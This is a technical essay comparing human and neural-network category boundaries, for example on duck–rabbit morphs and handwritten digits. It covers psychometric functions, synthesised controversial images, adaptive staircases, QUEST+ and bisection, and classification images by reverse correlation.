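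As a control, Hu and colleagues tested whether the classifiers could recognise generated ducks and rabbits at all. They made 120 pictures from the unmixed prompts, ten of each animal at each guidance scale, and took the more probable of the two labels as each classifier's answer. Seven classifiers labelled all 120 correctly, and AlexNet missed one rabbit. This rules out a general failure on generated animals but gives very little information about where the boundary lies. With slopes like those in the main experiment, a classifier with a PSE anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 would label almost every unmixed picture correctly.

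The control also doesn't show that the mixed pictures are good. A generator can produce perfect ducks and rabbits but still produce odd textures halfway between them. Because p_rabbit compares only the duck and rabbit labels, a network could also score close to 100% on a duck picture while assigning most of its probability to other labels.

Hu and colleagues leave the cause of the shift open, and it may depend on both the classifiers' training and the generated images. Earlier research found that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks rely more on texture and less on shape than people do. If Stable Diffusion adds fur before long ears, such a network will answer "rabbit" before people do. The network's reliance on texture would be real, but a generator that added the ears first could shrink or reverse the gap between networks and people.

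### Pictures on which networks disagree

Another way to compare boundaries is to find pictures on which two networks give different answers, and then ask people what they see. In 2020, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, in *Controversial stimuli*, synthesised such pictures for handwritten digits. To find one that network A recognises as a 3 and network B as a 7, they maximised the score

c = min{p_A(3), 1 − p_A(7), p_B(7), 1 − p_B(3)}.

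The score c is high only if A detects a 3 and no 7 while B detects a 7 and no 3. If p_A(3) = 0.90, p_A(7) = 0.05, p_B(7) = 0.80 and p_B(3) = 0.10, then c = 0.80. Golan and colleagues used a program that started from random pixels and changed the image in small steps to raise c, and they kept images that reached at least 0.75. No human answer can agree with both networks on such an image, so every answer is evidence against at least one of them.

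When both networks had learned only to map images to labels, people usually saw no digit in the images, even though one network confidently detected a 3 and the other a 7. Adding images without digits to one network's training did not prevent this. People did recognise digits when one of the pair was a generative model, which learns what images of each digit look like and chooses the digit that best accounts for the image. They usually saw the digit that the generative model was supposed to detect.

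Thirty people rated 720 of these images and 100 ordinary test digits, giving each digit from 0 to 9 a probability of being present. Golan and colleagues correlated the ratings with the outputs of nine models. A generative model matched the ratings best, but other people's average ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any model did. A second experiment tested seven models and 60 people on small photographs of ten kinds of object. The best model in that experiment combined generative training with ordinary classification training.

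The models ranked differently when tested only on ordinary test digits, where the networks trained only for classification predicted people's answers better than the leading generative model did. How human-like a network's boundaries appear therefore depends strongly on which images an experiment uses.

The method also avoids two weaknesses of the duck–rabbit comparison. Before making any digit images, Golan and colleagues calibrated each network by rescaling its scores so that its probabilities best fitted the true labels of the test digits. They also gave each digit its own probability, without requiring the ten to add up to one. A network's output could then indicate two digits or none, as a person's answer could. The duck–rabbit calculation treats every picture as one animal or the other, even if it looks like neither.

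### Pictures on a network's boundary

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, kept the idea of searching for boundaries but added a generator that had learned what handwritten digits look like. They call their method Boundary Alignment Manipulation. It starts with a diffusion model and corrects each of its noise-removal steps:

x_(t−1) = D(x_t) − γ∇ℓ(x_t).

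Here x_t is the partly noisy image, D is the generator's usual step, ℓ measures how far a classifier's output is from a chosen target, and γ sets the strength of the correction. The usual step makes the image more like a digit, while the correction pushes it toward the boundary.

They used two targets:

- Uncertainty guidance asks one classifier for equal probabilities on two digits, such as 3 and 7.
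- Controversial guidance asks one classifier for a confident 3 and another for a confident 7. This places the image between the two networks' boundaries, and it need not be a close call for either network.

Neither produces an ordered series. Each image is a separate point on or near a boundary, so there is no PSE. The experiment instead tests whether people also disagree about these images.

Four hundred participants each judged 500 images and could answer with any digit from 0 to 9. Wei and colleagues excluded 154 participants for failing check trials. The remaining 246 gave 116,715 answers to 19,943 images. This collection is called variMNIST, after the MNIST digits used to train the generator and classifiers.

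An image counts as a success if at least 80% of people's answers are one of its two target digits and each target gets at least 10%. It counts as biased if the two targets together reach 80% but one gets less than 10%. Otherwise it counts as a failure. On average, close to 80% of the images were either successes or biased, meaning that people mostly chose the intended digits. People also clearly disagreed about more than half of the images.

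These thresholds are easier to meet than they sound, because the average image received only about six answers. An image with five "3" answers and one "7" counts as a success. Careless answers probably explain few of these cases, since a careless answer would only occasionally be the other target digit. But six answers are too few to distinguish an image that divides people evenly from one that nine people in ten would call a 3. Testing whether the human boundary runs through the same image as the network's would require many more answers per image.

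A stronger test is whether a network is most uncertain about the images that most divide people. For VGG, one of the five classifiers, the rank correlation between uncertainty and human disagreement was only 0.08 before any training on human answers. The correlation may be low partly because uncertainty guidance deliberately gives every image a similar degree of uncertainty, leaving little variation to correlate with disagreement. Still, the result is no evidence that an ordinary digit classifier's uncertainty predicts which images will divide people.

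After Wei and colleagues trained the classifiers further on a mixture of ordinary digits and variMNIST, which includes people's answers, VGG's correlation rose to 0.74. The classifiers predicted people's answers about 20 percentage points more accurately, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary digits. Adapting a separate copy to each participant added about five points on that person's own answers and improved the predictions for 241 of the 246 people. Most of this extra gain came on images that people disagreed about, as one would expect if individuals differ consistently in where they divide a 3 from a 7.

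To check that these differences were real, Wei and colleagues brought 18 new people into the laboratory and grouped them into 18 pairs, with each person in two. Everyone first judged about 500 images, and the researchers fitted a model to each person. For each pair, they then made about 180 new images meant to make one person answer with one digit and the partner with another. The share of images on which partners chose different target digits rose by only about three percentage points over the first round. When partners did choose differently, each person gave the intended digit more often, by about 12 percentage points, so the fitted models had captured something about who would see which digit.

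The generator probably explains much of the difference between these images and the earlier synthetic ones. Golan and colleagues started from random pixels, and when they used pairs of ordinary classifiers, they got images in which people saw nothing recognizable. The diffusion model keeps the search close to real handwriting, where people and networks have more in common. So the human disagreement in variMNIST supports a resemblance between network and human boundaries only among images that look like digits.

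### Sensitivity inside the network

In *Category learning in deep neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) followed a network along a series of steps, which the digit experiments so far did not do. Their series morphs a 4 into a 9, two digits that are easy to confuse. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and reconstructs it, and interpolated between the compressed versions of two test images to get 31 pictures that all resemble handwritten digits.

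The classifier had two hidden layers of 256 units, with random noise added to the second. The noise makes it possible to compute Fisher information, which measures how well noisy responses separate neighbouring stimuli. Before training, the network was not especially sensitive at the boundary. After training, its Fisher information was largest around the point where the answer changed from 4 to 9. The same 31 pictures went through the network both times, so uneven steps in the morph alone could not have produced the change.

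Their theory explains why training should do this. Let P(a) be the true probability that the picture at step a is a 9, given how the two digits vary. The information that a small step carries about the category is

F(a) = P′(a)² / [P(a)(1 − P(a))],

and efficient training should make the network's internal sensitivity follow F. If P is a logistic curve with steepness β, then F(a) = β²P(a)(1 − P(a)). This is greatest where P = 0.5, and its value there is β²/4, or four times the square of the curve's slope. The network therefore separates neighbouring pictures best where a small change matters most for the label.

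The peak of internal sensitivity need not fall exactly on the category boundary. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show that when two bell-shaped categories have different spreads, the peak shifts toward the more variable one, usually by a small amount. A boundary estimated from the peak would therefore usually be close, but consistently off in that direction.

A simpler measure, the cosine distance between the network's activity for one picture and for the next, matched the Fisher information almost exactly once both were on the same scale. Experimenters can compute it for large networks where the full calculation is impractical. The results also held for a morph from 1 to 7 and for a network with four hidden layers. No people judged either morph, so these experiments show how a network's sensitivity changes along a continuum but not whether people would change their answer at the same picture.

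### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words. In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) tested nine open ones: five versions of LLaVA, plus Qwen2-VL-7B, SmolVLM, IDEFICS2-8B and InstructBLIP. They used a diffusion model to make drawings that show a duck's head in one orientation and a rabbit's head after a quarter turn. They kept 50 of 100 drawings. Another model had named each of these correctly in both orientations at least four times out of five.

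The continuum is the angle of the drawing. At each angle, Takatsuki and colleagues recorded the probability that the next word of the answer would begin "bird" or "rabbit". They fitted a logistic curve to these probabilities and took its 50% point as the boundary. Depending on the model, between 37 and 44 of the 50 drawings gave a usable boundary. The answer did not reverse for control pictures with a duck and a rabbit side by side.

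According to earlier published work, people also change their answer when an ambiguous drawing is rotated, but no people judged these 50 drawings. Takatsuki and colleagues also shifted each drawing's curve to put its boundary at zero degrees before averaging. The averages therefore show that the models' answers reverse, but cannot show whether they reverse at the same angle as a person's would.

The wording of the question also affects a vision-language model's answer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, hints such as "It starts with 'r'" raised the probability of the hinted animal to between 0.23 and 0.43 when the drawing was ambiguous, but to no more than 0.05 when the picture showed only the other animal. A PSE for a vision-language model is therefore hard to interpret without the exact question.

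A model may show a measurable boundary when it must choose between two answers but not when it describes an image freely. Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, collected 40 descriptions of each of 83 ambiguous pictures from LLaVA-1.6-7B. For ten pictures, at least 95% of the descriptions mentioned neither interpretation. When the question offered two answers, the model chose one for all ten. It favoured one side by at least 70 to 30 on seven of them and split almost evenly on the other three, which were drawings of a cube. A two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) task would therefore give a psychometric function for pictures like these, even though the model's free descriptions rarely mention either category.

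Related tests exist for larger and more recent models. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) used ten generator settings at a time with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL 235B. On each trial, a model compared two images and chose the one that better fitted a word such as "trustworthy" or "expensive". Thousands of choices show which settings a model associates with the word, but not where its answer changes from one category to another. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* fitted psychometric functions to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and other models, but these locate the contrast at which a model reports seeing any pattern.

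Hu and colleagues list Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-VL, PaliGemma and the self-supervised vision model DINOv2 as candidates for their duck–rabbit test, but they did not test any of them. Qwen2-VL has since been given the rotation test, without human participants. None of these studies compares people's PSEs with those of any vision-language model, including Claude, Gemini and GPT, on the same generated morph.

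## When does an adaptive staircase help in testing a network?

Hu and colleagues chose their five duck–rabbit mixtures before collecting any answers. This is the method of constant stimuli, in which the experimenter fixes a set of steps in advance, tests each one many times in random order, and fits a psychometric function to the answers. An adaptive staircase instead uses the answers so far to choose the next step. Psychologists developed staircases because people are slow and get tired. A classifier doesn't tire, and it usually gives the same answer to the same picture, so using a staircase on one requires a different reason.

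### What a fixed set of steps costs

On a logistic curve of known steepness β, one answer at step a adds β²P(a)(1 − P(a)) to the precision of the PSE, which is largest where P = 0.5. The invented classifier from the first section has a PSE of 0.45 and β = 30, with 20 pictures at each of five steps. If we ignore lapses, 40 of the 100 pictures, those at 0.4 and 0.5, supply 93% of the information about the PSE.

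Those 60 pictures are still useful because, as Levitt (1971) points out in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, wide coverage lets the experimenter check whether the curve has the assumed shape. It also helps in estimating the curve's spread, which determines its slope. For an S-shaped curve based on the normal distribution, answers to pictures 1.57 standard deviations from the midpoint give the most information about the spread. Answers at one standard deviation give about 70% of the maximum information about both the midpoint and the spread.

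### The up-down staircase

The simple staircase moves one step down after a "rabbit" answer and one step up after a "duck" answer. A reversal is a trial at which the direction changes. The invented run below starts at 0.60 and moves in steps of 0.05.

| Trial | Step a | Answer | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | rabbit | down |
| 2 | 0.55 | rabbit | down |
| 3 | 0.50 | rabbit | down |
| 4 | 0.45 | duck | up (reversal) |
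| 5 | 0.50 | rabbit | down (reversal) |
| 6 | 0.45 | rabbit | down |
| 7 | 0.40 | duck | up (reversal) |
| 8 | 0.45 | duck | up |
| 9 | 0.50 | rabbit | down (reversal) |
| 10 | 0.45 | duck | up (reversal) |
| 11 | 0.50 | rabbit | down (reversal) |

The average of the six reversal steps, 0.467, is the estimate of the PSE. Levitt recommends at least six or eight reversals. The staircase stays near the PSE because moves up and down are equally likely there.

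A 50% target is no use in a task where guessing already gives 50% correct answers. The two-down one-up rule aims higher. It makes the task harder after two correct answers in a row and easier after any error. ("Down" refers to fainter, and so harder, stimuli.) If p is the probability of a correct answer at the current level, the probability of moving down is p². The probability of moving up is (1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 1 − p², for an error on the first or the second trial. The two balance when

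p² = 0.5, so p = √0.5 ≈ 0.707.

A staircase that makes the task harder after two correct answers in a row and easier after each error settles near the level that gives 70.7% correct answers, where the probability p of a correct answer satisfies p² = 0.5. Requiring three correct answers in a row gives p³ = 0.5 and a target of 79.4%.

Suppose the nuisance continuum is snow, starting at level 3. Two correct answers raise the snow to level 4, and a correct answer followed by an error returns it to 3. Two more correct answers raise it to 4 again, and an immediate error returns it to 3. These four moves take seven answers.

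On a morph, the same rule settles at the step with 70.7% "rabbit" answers, not at the PSE. For the invented classifier, that step would be near 0.479. The mirror-image rule, which moves up after two "duck" answers, would settle near 0.421. Running both rules in random alternation also gives the slope, because the two steps are 1.76/β apart.

For staircases whose steps shrink as the test goes on, Levitt reports that an initial step twice the best size reduces efficiency by 25%, while an initial step half the best size eliminates nearly all of it. When the best size is uncertain, it is safer to start with large steps.

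### Choosing the most informative picture

A staircase chooses the next stimulus using only the latest answer or two, while Bayesian procedures use every answer so far. They start with a list of possible PSEs and a probability for each, and after every answer they multiply each probability by how likely that answer would be if that PSE were correct. QUEST (1983) assumes a fixed slope and, as King-Smith (1994) describes, places each trial at the threshold that is currently most likely. Psi (1999) also estimates the slope, and chooses the stimulus expected to leave the least uncertainty after the answer. *QUEST+* (2017) extends this approach to any number of stimulus dimensions, curve parameters and possible answers.

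Suppose the PSE is equally likely to be 0.40 or 0.50, and β = 30. A picture at 0.45 gets the answer "rabbit" with probability 0.82 if the PSE is 0.40 and 0.18 if it is 0.50, so either answer moves the odds from even to 82 against 18. A picture at 0.60 would almost certainly get "rabbit" in both cases, which would move the odds only to 51 against 49. The uncertainty about the PSE, measured as entropy, falls from 1 bit to 0.68 bits with the first picture and to an expected 0.98 bits with the second, so Psi would choose 0.45.

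Adaptive methods save trials with people. Paire, Hillairet de Boisferon and Paeye (2022), in *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations*, tested the same participants with constant stimuli (180 to 184 trials), three interleaved staircases (76 to 115 trials on average) and QUEST+ (64 trials). Participants judged the size of a disk, the tilt of a striped patch, or which of two patches appeared first. The average PSE did not differ significantly between methods in any task. For disks, it was 1.57 degrees of visual angle with constant stimuli and 1.58 with QUEST+.

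The two procedures agreed less well on slopes. QUEST+ made people look more sensitive. For disks, the just-noticeable difference (half the distance between the 25% and 75% points) was 0.075 degrees with QUEST+ and 0.096 degrees with constant stimuli. Any comparison of slopes between a network and people should therefore use the same procedure for both.

In *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026) report a larger advantage with simulated observers. At 120 trials, psi-marginal, a version of Psi that concentrates on the threshold, was 3.6 times as precise as constant stimuli. But the constant stimuli were at a disadvantage because their nine levels ran from 1 to 3,000 seconds of arc, to cover very poor vision as well as good. Most experimenters would have put the levels closer to the likely threshold.

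### Several settings at once

Bayesian procedures of this kind need a formula for the curve and a table with a probability for each combination of its parameter values. With 20 values for each of six parameters, the table has 64 million entries. *Bayesian adaptive estimation of high-dimensional psychometric functions* puts the practical limit of QUEST+ at about four dimensions.

Instead of using a formula, Gaussian-process methods assume only that similar stimuli tend to have similar answer probabilities. A function called a kernel specifies how quickly that similarity fades with distance. The aim is to find the whole region of stimuli where the answer probability is above or below a threshold. *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes* (2025) takes this approach to visual experiments with yes-or-no answers. According to simulations in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli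 Level Set Estimation* (2022), mapping the region well in many dimensions depends on working out how each possible answer would change the estimate before choosing the next stimulus.

Bruin, Kosinka and Tursun (2024), in *NEST*, replaced the Gaussian process with a small neural network retrained after every answer. Their rule favours stimuli where the estimated curve is steep, where the estimate is uncertain, where no earlier trial lies nearby, and where a new answer would change the estimate most.

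The main reduction in trials was measured in people. Five participants needed an average of 731 trials, over 60 to 80 minutes, to map how well they saw flickering patterns that varied in five settings. An earlier study of the same question needed about 5,000 trials and 240 minutes per person, but it tested different participants and ran a separate adaptive procedure for each of 162 combinations of settings. The sevenfold reduction in trials is relative to that design, and a better fixed design might have narrowed the gap.

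The adaptive methods were compared for accuracy on simulated observers. QUEST+ was best with one or two settings and a known formula. With four settings, its total error over the run was 111, against 44 for NEST. With eight settings, two Gaussian-process methods had less total error than NEST, although NEST had the lower error by the end. For a single duck–rabbit continuum, these results favour QUEST+, the older method.

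### Bisection

For a deterministic network and a single seed, bisection is simpler than any of these. This is the binary search that Paiton and colleagues used. The experimenter checks that a = 0 gives "duck" and a = 1 gives "rabbit", then keeps halving the interval in which the answer changes. After ten more queries, the interval is 2⁻¹⁰ wide, or about 0.001.

A staircase with steps of 0.05 would do much worse on the same series. Once it reached the crossing, it would keep alternating between the steps on either side, and further answers would add nothing. If Psi were set up for an observer that never errs, with every PSE equally likely at the start, it would test the midpoint each time, which is bisection.

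The search can be even faster if the scores are available. Suppose the rabbit score minus the duck score is −1.2 at a = 0.4 and +0.8 at a = 0.5. A straight line between these points crosses zero at a = 0.46, which is a better next query than the midpoint, 0.45, if the scores change smoothly.

Levitt values the staircase's ability to follow an observer whose threshold drifts during the test, but the threshold of a network with fixed weights does not drift, so this ability does not help. Earlier trials also cannot influence a classifier that receives each picture separately. They could influence a vision-language model that receives all the trials in one conversation, so each trial should use a new conversation.

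### When the answers vary

Bisection depends on every answer being right. If the invented classifier's answers are random draws from its probabilities, a picture at 0.5 gets "duck" 18% of the time. After that answer, bisection would discard everything below 0.5, including the true PSE of 0.45, and never test that range again. A staircase would take one step in the wrong direction, and later answers would soon correct it.

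Testing a network often doesn't require sampling answers. Hu and colleagues, for example, had the exact value of p_rabbit for every picture, whereas 100 sampled answers would estimate it with a standard error of up to five percentage points. Sampling is hard to avoid mainly with models that return text and no probabilities, so a staircase or QUEST+ makes most sense for those models.

Answers also vary when each trial uses a new seed, even if the network is deterministic. A staircase then settles near the median crossing, provided each seed crosses once. Suppose the crossings follow the invented curve. Bisecting 100 seeds takes 1,200 pictures, counting the two ends of each series, and gives the median with a standard error of about 0.007. Testing 100 new seeds once each at the median, a = 0.45, would give the same standard error with 100 pictures. A staircase has to find the median first,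 so it would need more than 100 pictures, but probably far fewer than 1,200.

That saving matters because generating a picture usually takes much more computation than classifying it. Stable Diffusion runs its network dozens of times to make one picture, while ResNet-50 runs once to label it. Having people check the pictures would add to the time needed. If the pictures already exist, or a renderer can make them with very little computation, I see little reason to complicate the test of a single continuum with a staircase.

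Bisection takes more pictures, but it finds the crossing for every seed, so it gives the spread of the crossings as well as their median. Five halvings are enough for this, because they narrow the interval to 0.03, about half the standard deviation of the crossings in this example. Stopping at five instead of ten reduces the total to 700 pictures.

That spread is easy to confuse with the precision of a single crossing. Suppose bisection puts the crossings of five seeds at 0.36, 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 and 0.53, each to within 0.001. Their mean is 0.44, their standard deviation is 0.064 and the standard error of the mean is 0.029. More halvings would reduce only the 0.001 uncertainty in each crossing, while more seeds would reduce the standard error. Neither would reduce the standard deviation, which describes how much the position of the boundary depends on the picture. If a paper bisects one seed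 and reports "0.430 ± 0.001", the 0.001 is the precision of that one crossing and gives almost no information about where the crossing would be for another picture of a duck.

### More than one crossing

A staircase assumes that the share of positive answers rises steadily with the stimulus, at least over the range tested, and Levitt regards this assumption as essential. Bisection also describes the whole series only if the series crosses the decision boundary only once. Generated continua can easily break this condition, as suggested by the straight lines between ship images that left the class "ship" and came back.

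A network might classify the images in a series as "duck" up to a = 0.22, "rabbit" from there to 0.31, "duck" again to 0.64 and "rabbit" to the end. Bisection tests 0.5 (duck), 0.75 (rabbit) and 0.625 (duck), then converges on the crossing at 0.64 without testing anything below 0.5. A staircase with steps of 0.05 that starts at 0.60 alternates between 0.60 and 0.65. One that starts at 0.30 moves down and then alternates between 0.20 and 0.25. Each staircase seems to have found a single boundary, but their estimates differ by 0.4.

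Neither a staircase nor bisection can settle on the crossing at 0.31, whatever the starting point, because the answer there changes from "rabbit" to "duck". A staircase moves down after "rabbit" and up after "duck", so near this crossing it always moves away. Bisection keeps a "duck" at its lower end and a "rabbit" at its upper end, so it always closes in on a change from duck to rabbit.

The remedy is to run a coarse sweep first. Testing 21 pictures, spaced 0.05 apart from 0 to 1, shows changes between 0.20 and 0.25, between 0.30 and 0.35, and between 0.60 and 0.65. Halving each of these intervals six times then locates all three crossings to within 0.001, using 39 pictures in total. The sweep should record the network's top label as well as the duck and rabbit scores, in case a third class wins at some step.

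A sweep can still miss narrow regions. With a spacing of 0.05, it has only a one-in-five chance of landing in a region 0.01 wide. The borders that Lobashev and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion's noise space are too finely patterned for any practical spacing to capture. Sweeping a sample of seeds also leaves some doubt. If none of 20 seeds has an extra crossing, as many as 14% of all seeds could still have one, at 95% confidence. Papers should therefore report the spacing and the number of seeds. The first point of failure along a nuisance continuum, which the benchmark CNS-Bench records, calls for the same caution because a classifier may recover farther along.

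Pooling seeds can hide multiple crossings completely. If every seed has three crossings, but in different places, the share of "rabbit" answers may still rise smoothly, and a staircase that uses a new seed on each trial would show nothing unusual.

Chopin and colleagues simulated observers in a study of depth perception, in which accuracy can rise with the difference between the two eyes' images and then fall when the difference gets too large. When the fitted curve could only rise, the median error exceeded 4,000% for every method, including constant stimuli. When the curve could also fall, every method's median error dropped below 5%. A fixed design therefore does not prevent these errors by itself, because someone still has to look at the answers before fitting the curve.

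The drawback of the more flexible curve is that, with constant stimuli, it produced a measurable threshold for 56% to 62% of observers who were answering at random. With psi-marginal, the figure was about 4% at 60 trials and well under 1% at 120.

Simulations by Bruin and colleagues show a similar failure with two settings. One of their test functions has a ring-shaped region, so a line through the middle crosses its edge four times. A rule that always tested the steepest part of the current estimate had 43% more total error than points scattered at random, because it kept testing around the first edge it found. The full NEST rule, which also explores, beat random points by only 3% on the ring, compared with 42% on the four-setting function. When a boundary has a complicated shape, a well-spread set of fixed points may work nearly as well as points chosen adaptively.

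### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared a staircase with a fixed design on the same image classifier and the same generated continuum, though researchers have used each separately. RichardWebster and colleagues noted that models could be tested either way, and used preset levels for theirs. *Psychlab* (2018), a simulated psychology laboratory for artificial agents, includes staircases among its methods. *Prediction of progressive lens performance from neural network simulations* (2021) used a staircase to measure the visual acuity of an image network, whose task was to report which way the gap in a ring faced. Over 30 trials, the gap shrank after correct answers and grew after errors, and the procedure was run ten times to even out small fluctuations. *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up of GPT-5.5's Implicit Reading of Visual Encoding* (2026) sampled its stimuli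 across controlled ranges of values.

The evidence that adaptive methods save trials therefore comes from people and simulated observers, and applying it to classifiers is an inference. That inference would be easy to test. An experimenter could generate a 1,000-step continuum from each of 200 seeds, store a classifier's answers to all 200,000 pictures, and treat the points where the answers change as the ground truth. The experimenter could then run every staircase, bisection and fixed design on the stored answers thousands of times without generating more pictures. Human participants could not supply such a table because they would tire and learn long before the end.

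## What can a classification image recover from a network?

Staircases and bisection find where a network's answer changes along one continuum. The experimenter chooses in advance what varies along it, so neither method can show whether other features would also change the answer. In reverse correlation, the experimenter instead varies the stimulus at random, records the network's answers, and works out which features went with each answer. When the variation is pixel noise, the result is a picture called a classification image. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, credit Albert Ahumada with introducing the technique to vision research in 1996.

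### Sorting noise by the answer

Suppose an observer has to decide whether a noisy picture contains signal 1, a faint duck, or signal 2, a faint rabbit. On each trial, the experimenter picks one of the signals, adds a new noise image and records the answer. The noise images then go into four piles, one for each combination of signal and answer. If n̄₁₂ is the average noise on trials with signal 1 and answer 2, and so on, the classification image is

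c = (n̄₁₂ + n̄₂₂) − (n̄₁₁ + n̄₂₁).

The averages contain only the noise, not the duck or the rabbit. Extra brightness made "rabbit" more likely in the bright areas of c and "duck" more likely in the dark areas.

A good observer makes few errors, but each error gives more information about how the observer decides than a correct answer does. Take an observer who is right on 84% of trials and bases each answer on a weighted sum of the pixels. On error trials, the noise has pushed that sum an average of 1.5 standard deviations toward the wrong answer. On correct trials, the average push is only 0.3 standard deviations toward the right answer. Ahumada (2001), in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*, recommends averaging the noise separately for error and correct trials before subtracting, so that the more numerous correct trials don't outweigh the errors.

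If the images are pure noise with no signal, they fall into only two groups, and the classification image c is the average of the images the network labels "rabbit" minus the average of those it labels "duck".

### A linear observer

A linear observer computes w·x + b, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and answers "rabbit" when the result is above zero. The weights w, arranged as a picture, are the observer's template. We assume the noise is white and Gaussian, meaning each pixel gets an independent draw from the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ.

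Any noise image splits into a part that lies along w and a remainder at right angles to it. In white Gaussian noise the two are independent. The answer depends only on the part along w, so the remainder averages to zero in every pile, and c must point along w. If the observer answers "rabbit" to half of the pure-noise images, the part along w averages +σ√(2/π) behind "rabbit" and −σ√(2/π) behind "duck". This gives

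c = 2σ√(2/π) · w/‖w‖ ≈ 1.6σ · w/‖w‖.

The classification image is therefore the template multiplied by a constant. Its pattern does not determine the length of w or the constant b. This observer's decision boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to w, so the pattern gives the surface's orientation but not its position.

A psychometric function shows where a network's decision changes, which a classification image does not. Borji and Lin measured one along a continuum from pure noise to a clear digit. When they raised the constants in the last layer of their network, the curve moved toward the noise end, so the network recognised the target digit from a weaker signal.

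Borji and Lin also tested the method where the correct answer was known. A unit in the first layer of an image network applies a fixed set of weights to a small patch, much as a linear observer does. They fed the network a million noise patterns, averaged the patterns according to each unit's response, and recovered the filters the network had learned in training.

### A nonlinear network

Most networks are far from linear, but the average still has an exact meaning. Let q(x) be the probability that the network answers "rabbit" to one exact picture x, and let p be the share of "rabbit" answers when the experimenter adds noise n to a base picture x. Because the noise averages to zero overall, subtracting the two piles gives

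c = E[n q(x + n)] / [p(1 − p)],

where E means the average over the noise. The next step uses a result known as Stein's lemma. For a single pixel, the density φ of the bell curve satisfies nφ(n) = −σ²φ′(n), and integration by parts moves the derivative from φ to q. Repeating this for every pixel gives

c = σ² E[∇q(x + n)] / [p(1 − p)].

The classification image is proportional to the gradient of the answer probability, averaged over the noisy pictures. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) uses the same identity and points out that it also covers classifiers that return only a label. Such a classifier has q = 0 or q = 1 everywhere, so its ordinary gradient is zero except at the boundary, where q jumps. For these classifiers, the average gradient means the gradient of p, the share of "rabbit" answers, as the base picture changes. Only the places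 where the noisy pictures straddle the decision boundary contribute to this gradient, so the classification image is an average of the directions in which the boundary faces at those places.

Machine-learning researchers have developed related methods. SmoothGrad explains a network's output by averaging its gradient over noisy copies of a picture, and C-LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for such copies. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the two give the same explanation on average if they use the same Gaussian noise. According to *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), SmoothGrad approaches the ordinary gradient at the original picture as the noise shrinks. The noise level therefore determines how large a neighbourhood the classification image describes, and strong noise may give an average over pictures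 that look nothing like the original.

If an experimenter can compute gradients, averaging them usually takes far fewer pictures than sorting noise. For a linear score, a single gradient is the template. Sorting noise makes most sense when a model returns only its answers, or when comparing a model with people, whose gradients can't be computed.

The formula also connects the classification image to continua. Adding a small change δ to the base picture should change the share of "rabbit" answers by about

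p(1 − p) c·δ / σ².

If δ is one step of a duck–rabbit continuum, this predicts the slope of the psychometric function at that step, provided the pictures in the continuum carry the same noise. An experimenter could test the prediction by measuring the curve separately.

### Features that cancel

Suppose a network answers "rabbit" when two pixels, one at the tip of each ear, are both brighter than average or both darker, and "duck" otherwise. In the noise images that the network labels "rabbit", both pixels are bright half the time and dark half the time, so each averages to zero. Each also averages to zero in the "duck" images, so the classification image is blank at both pixels, even though the network's answer depends only on them.

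The average product of the two pixel values contains the missing information. It is +0.64σ² for images classified as "rabbit" and −0.64σ² for images classified as "duck". Neuroscientists use such products in a method called spike-triggered covariance. *Graphics Processing Unit-Accelerated Code for Computing Second-Order Wiener Kernels and Spike-Triggered Covariance* simulates a neuron that adds the outputs of two filters. The average stimulus before a spike was a mixture that matched neither filter, so the paper uses the covariance to separate them. *Figure-ground responsive fields of monkey V4 neurons estimated from natural image patches* describes a similar problem in real neurons, where regions with opposite effects can produce an average with no visible structure.

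Covariance analysis of a 28-by-28 image requires a separate estimate for each of the 307,720 different products of two of its 784 pixels (counting squares). Borji and Lin left this analysis to future work.

Averaging also blurs a feature that can appear in many places. If a network responds to an ear in any of 20 positions, the classification image will show a faint ear spread across all of them. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* mentions Tjan and Nandy's remedy, which is to analyse the noise that covered the signal on error trials.

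The four piles provide a partial check for nonlinearity. *Dynamic Reweighting of Auditory Modulation Filters* explains that a template observer should give the same picture whether or not the noise accompanied the target. An experimenter can compute one picture from the duck trials, n̄₁₂ − n̄₁₁, and another from the rabbit trials, n̄₂₂ − n̄₂₁. If the two differ by more than overall strength and estimation noise can explain, a single template does not describe the observer. Agreement is weaker evidence for a template, because the two-pixel network above would also give matching pictures, both blank.

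### How many noise images does it take?

For a noiseless, unbiased linear observer, the signal in c has a squared length of 8σ²/π, from the 1.6σ above. With N trials, each answer's average is based on about N/2 noise images. Subtracting them leaves random error with a variance of 4σ²/N in each pixel, or 4σ²d/N over d pixels. Signal and error are equal when

8σ²/π = 4σ²d/N, so N = πd/2.

| Picture | Values per picture, d | Trials for signal = error |
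|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, gray | 784 | 1,230 |
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 4,830 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 236,000 |

When signal equals error, the classification image is still grainy, and its expected correlation with the true template is about 0.71. For N trials and d pixels, this correlation is about 1/√(1 + πd/2N). For the 28-by-28 image, it rises to 0.94 after 10,000 trials and 0.999 after a million.

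These figures assume that the two answers are equally common. If the observer gives one answer on only 1% of trials, the 1,230 rises to about 10,900, and at one trial in a thousand it rises to about 69,000. A picture from near the PSE of a morph, where the two answers are about equally common, is therefore a good base picture.

### White noise and digit networks

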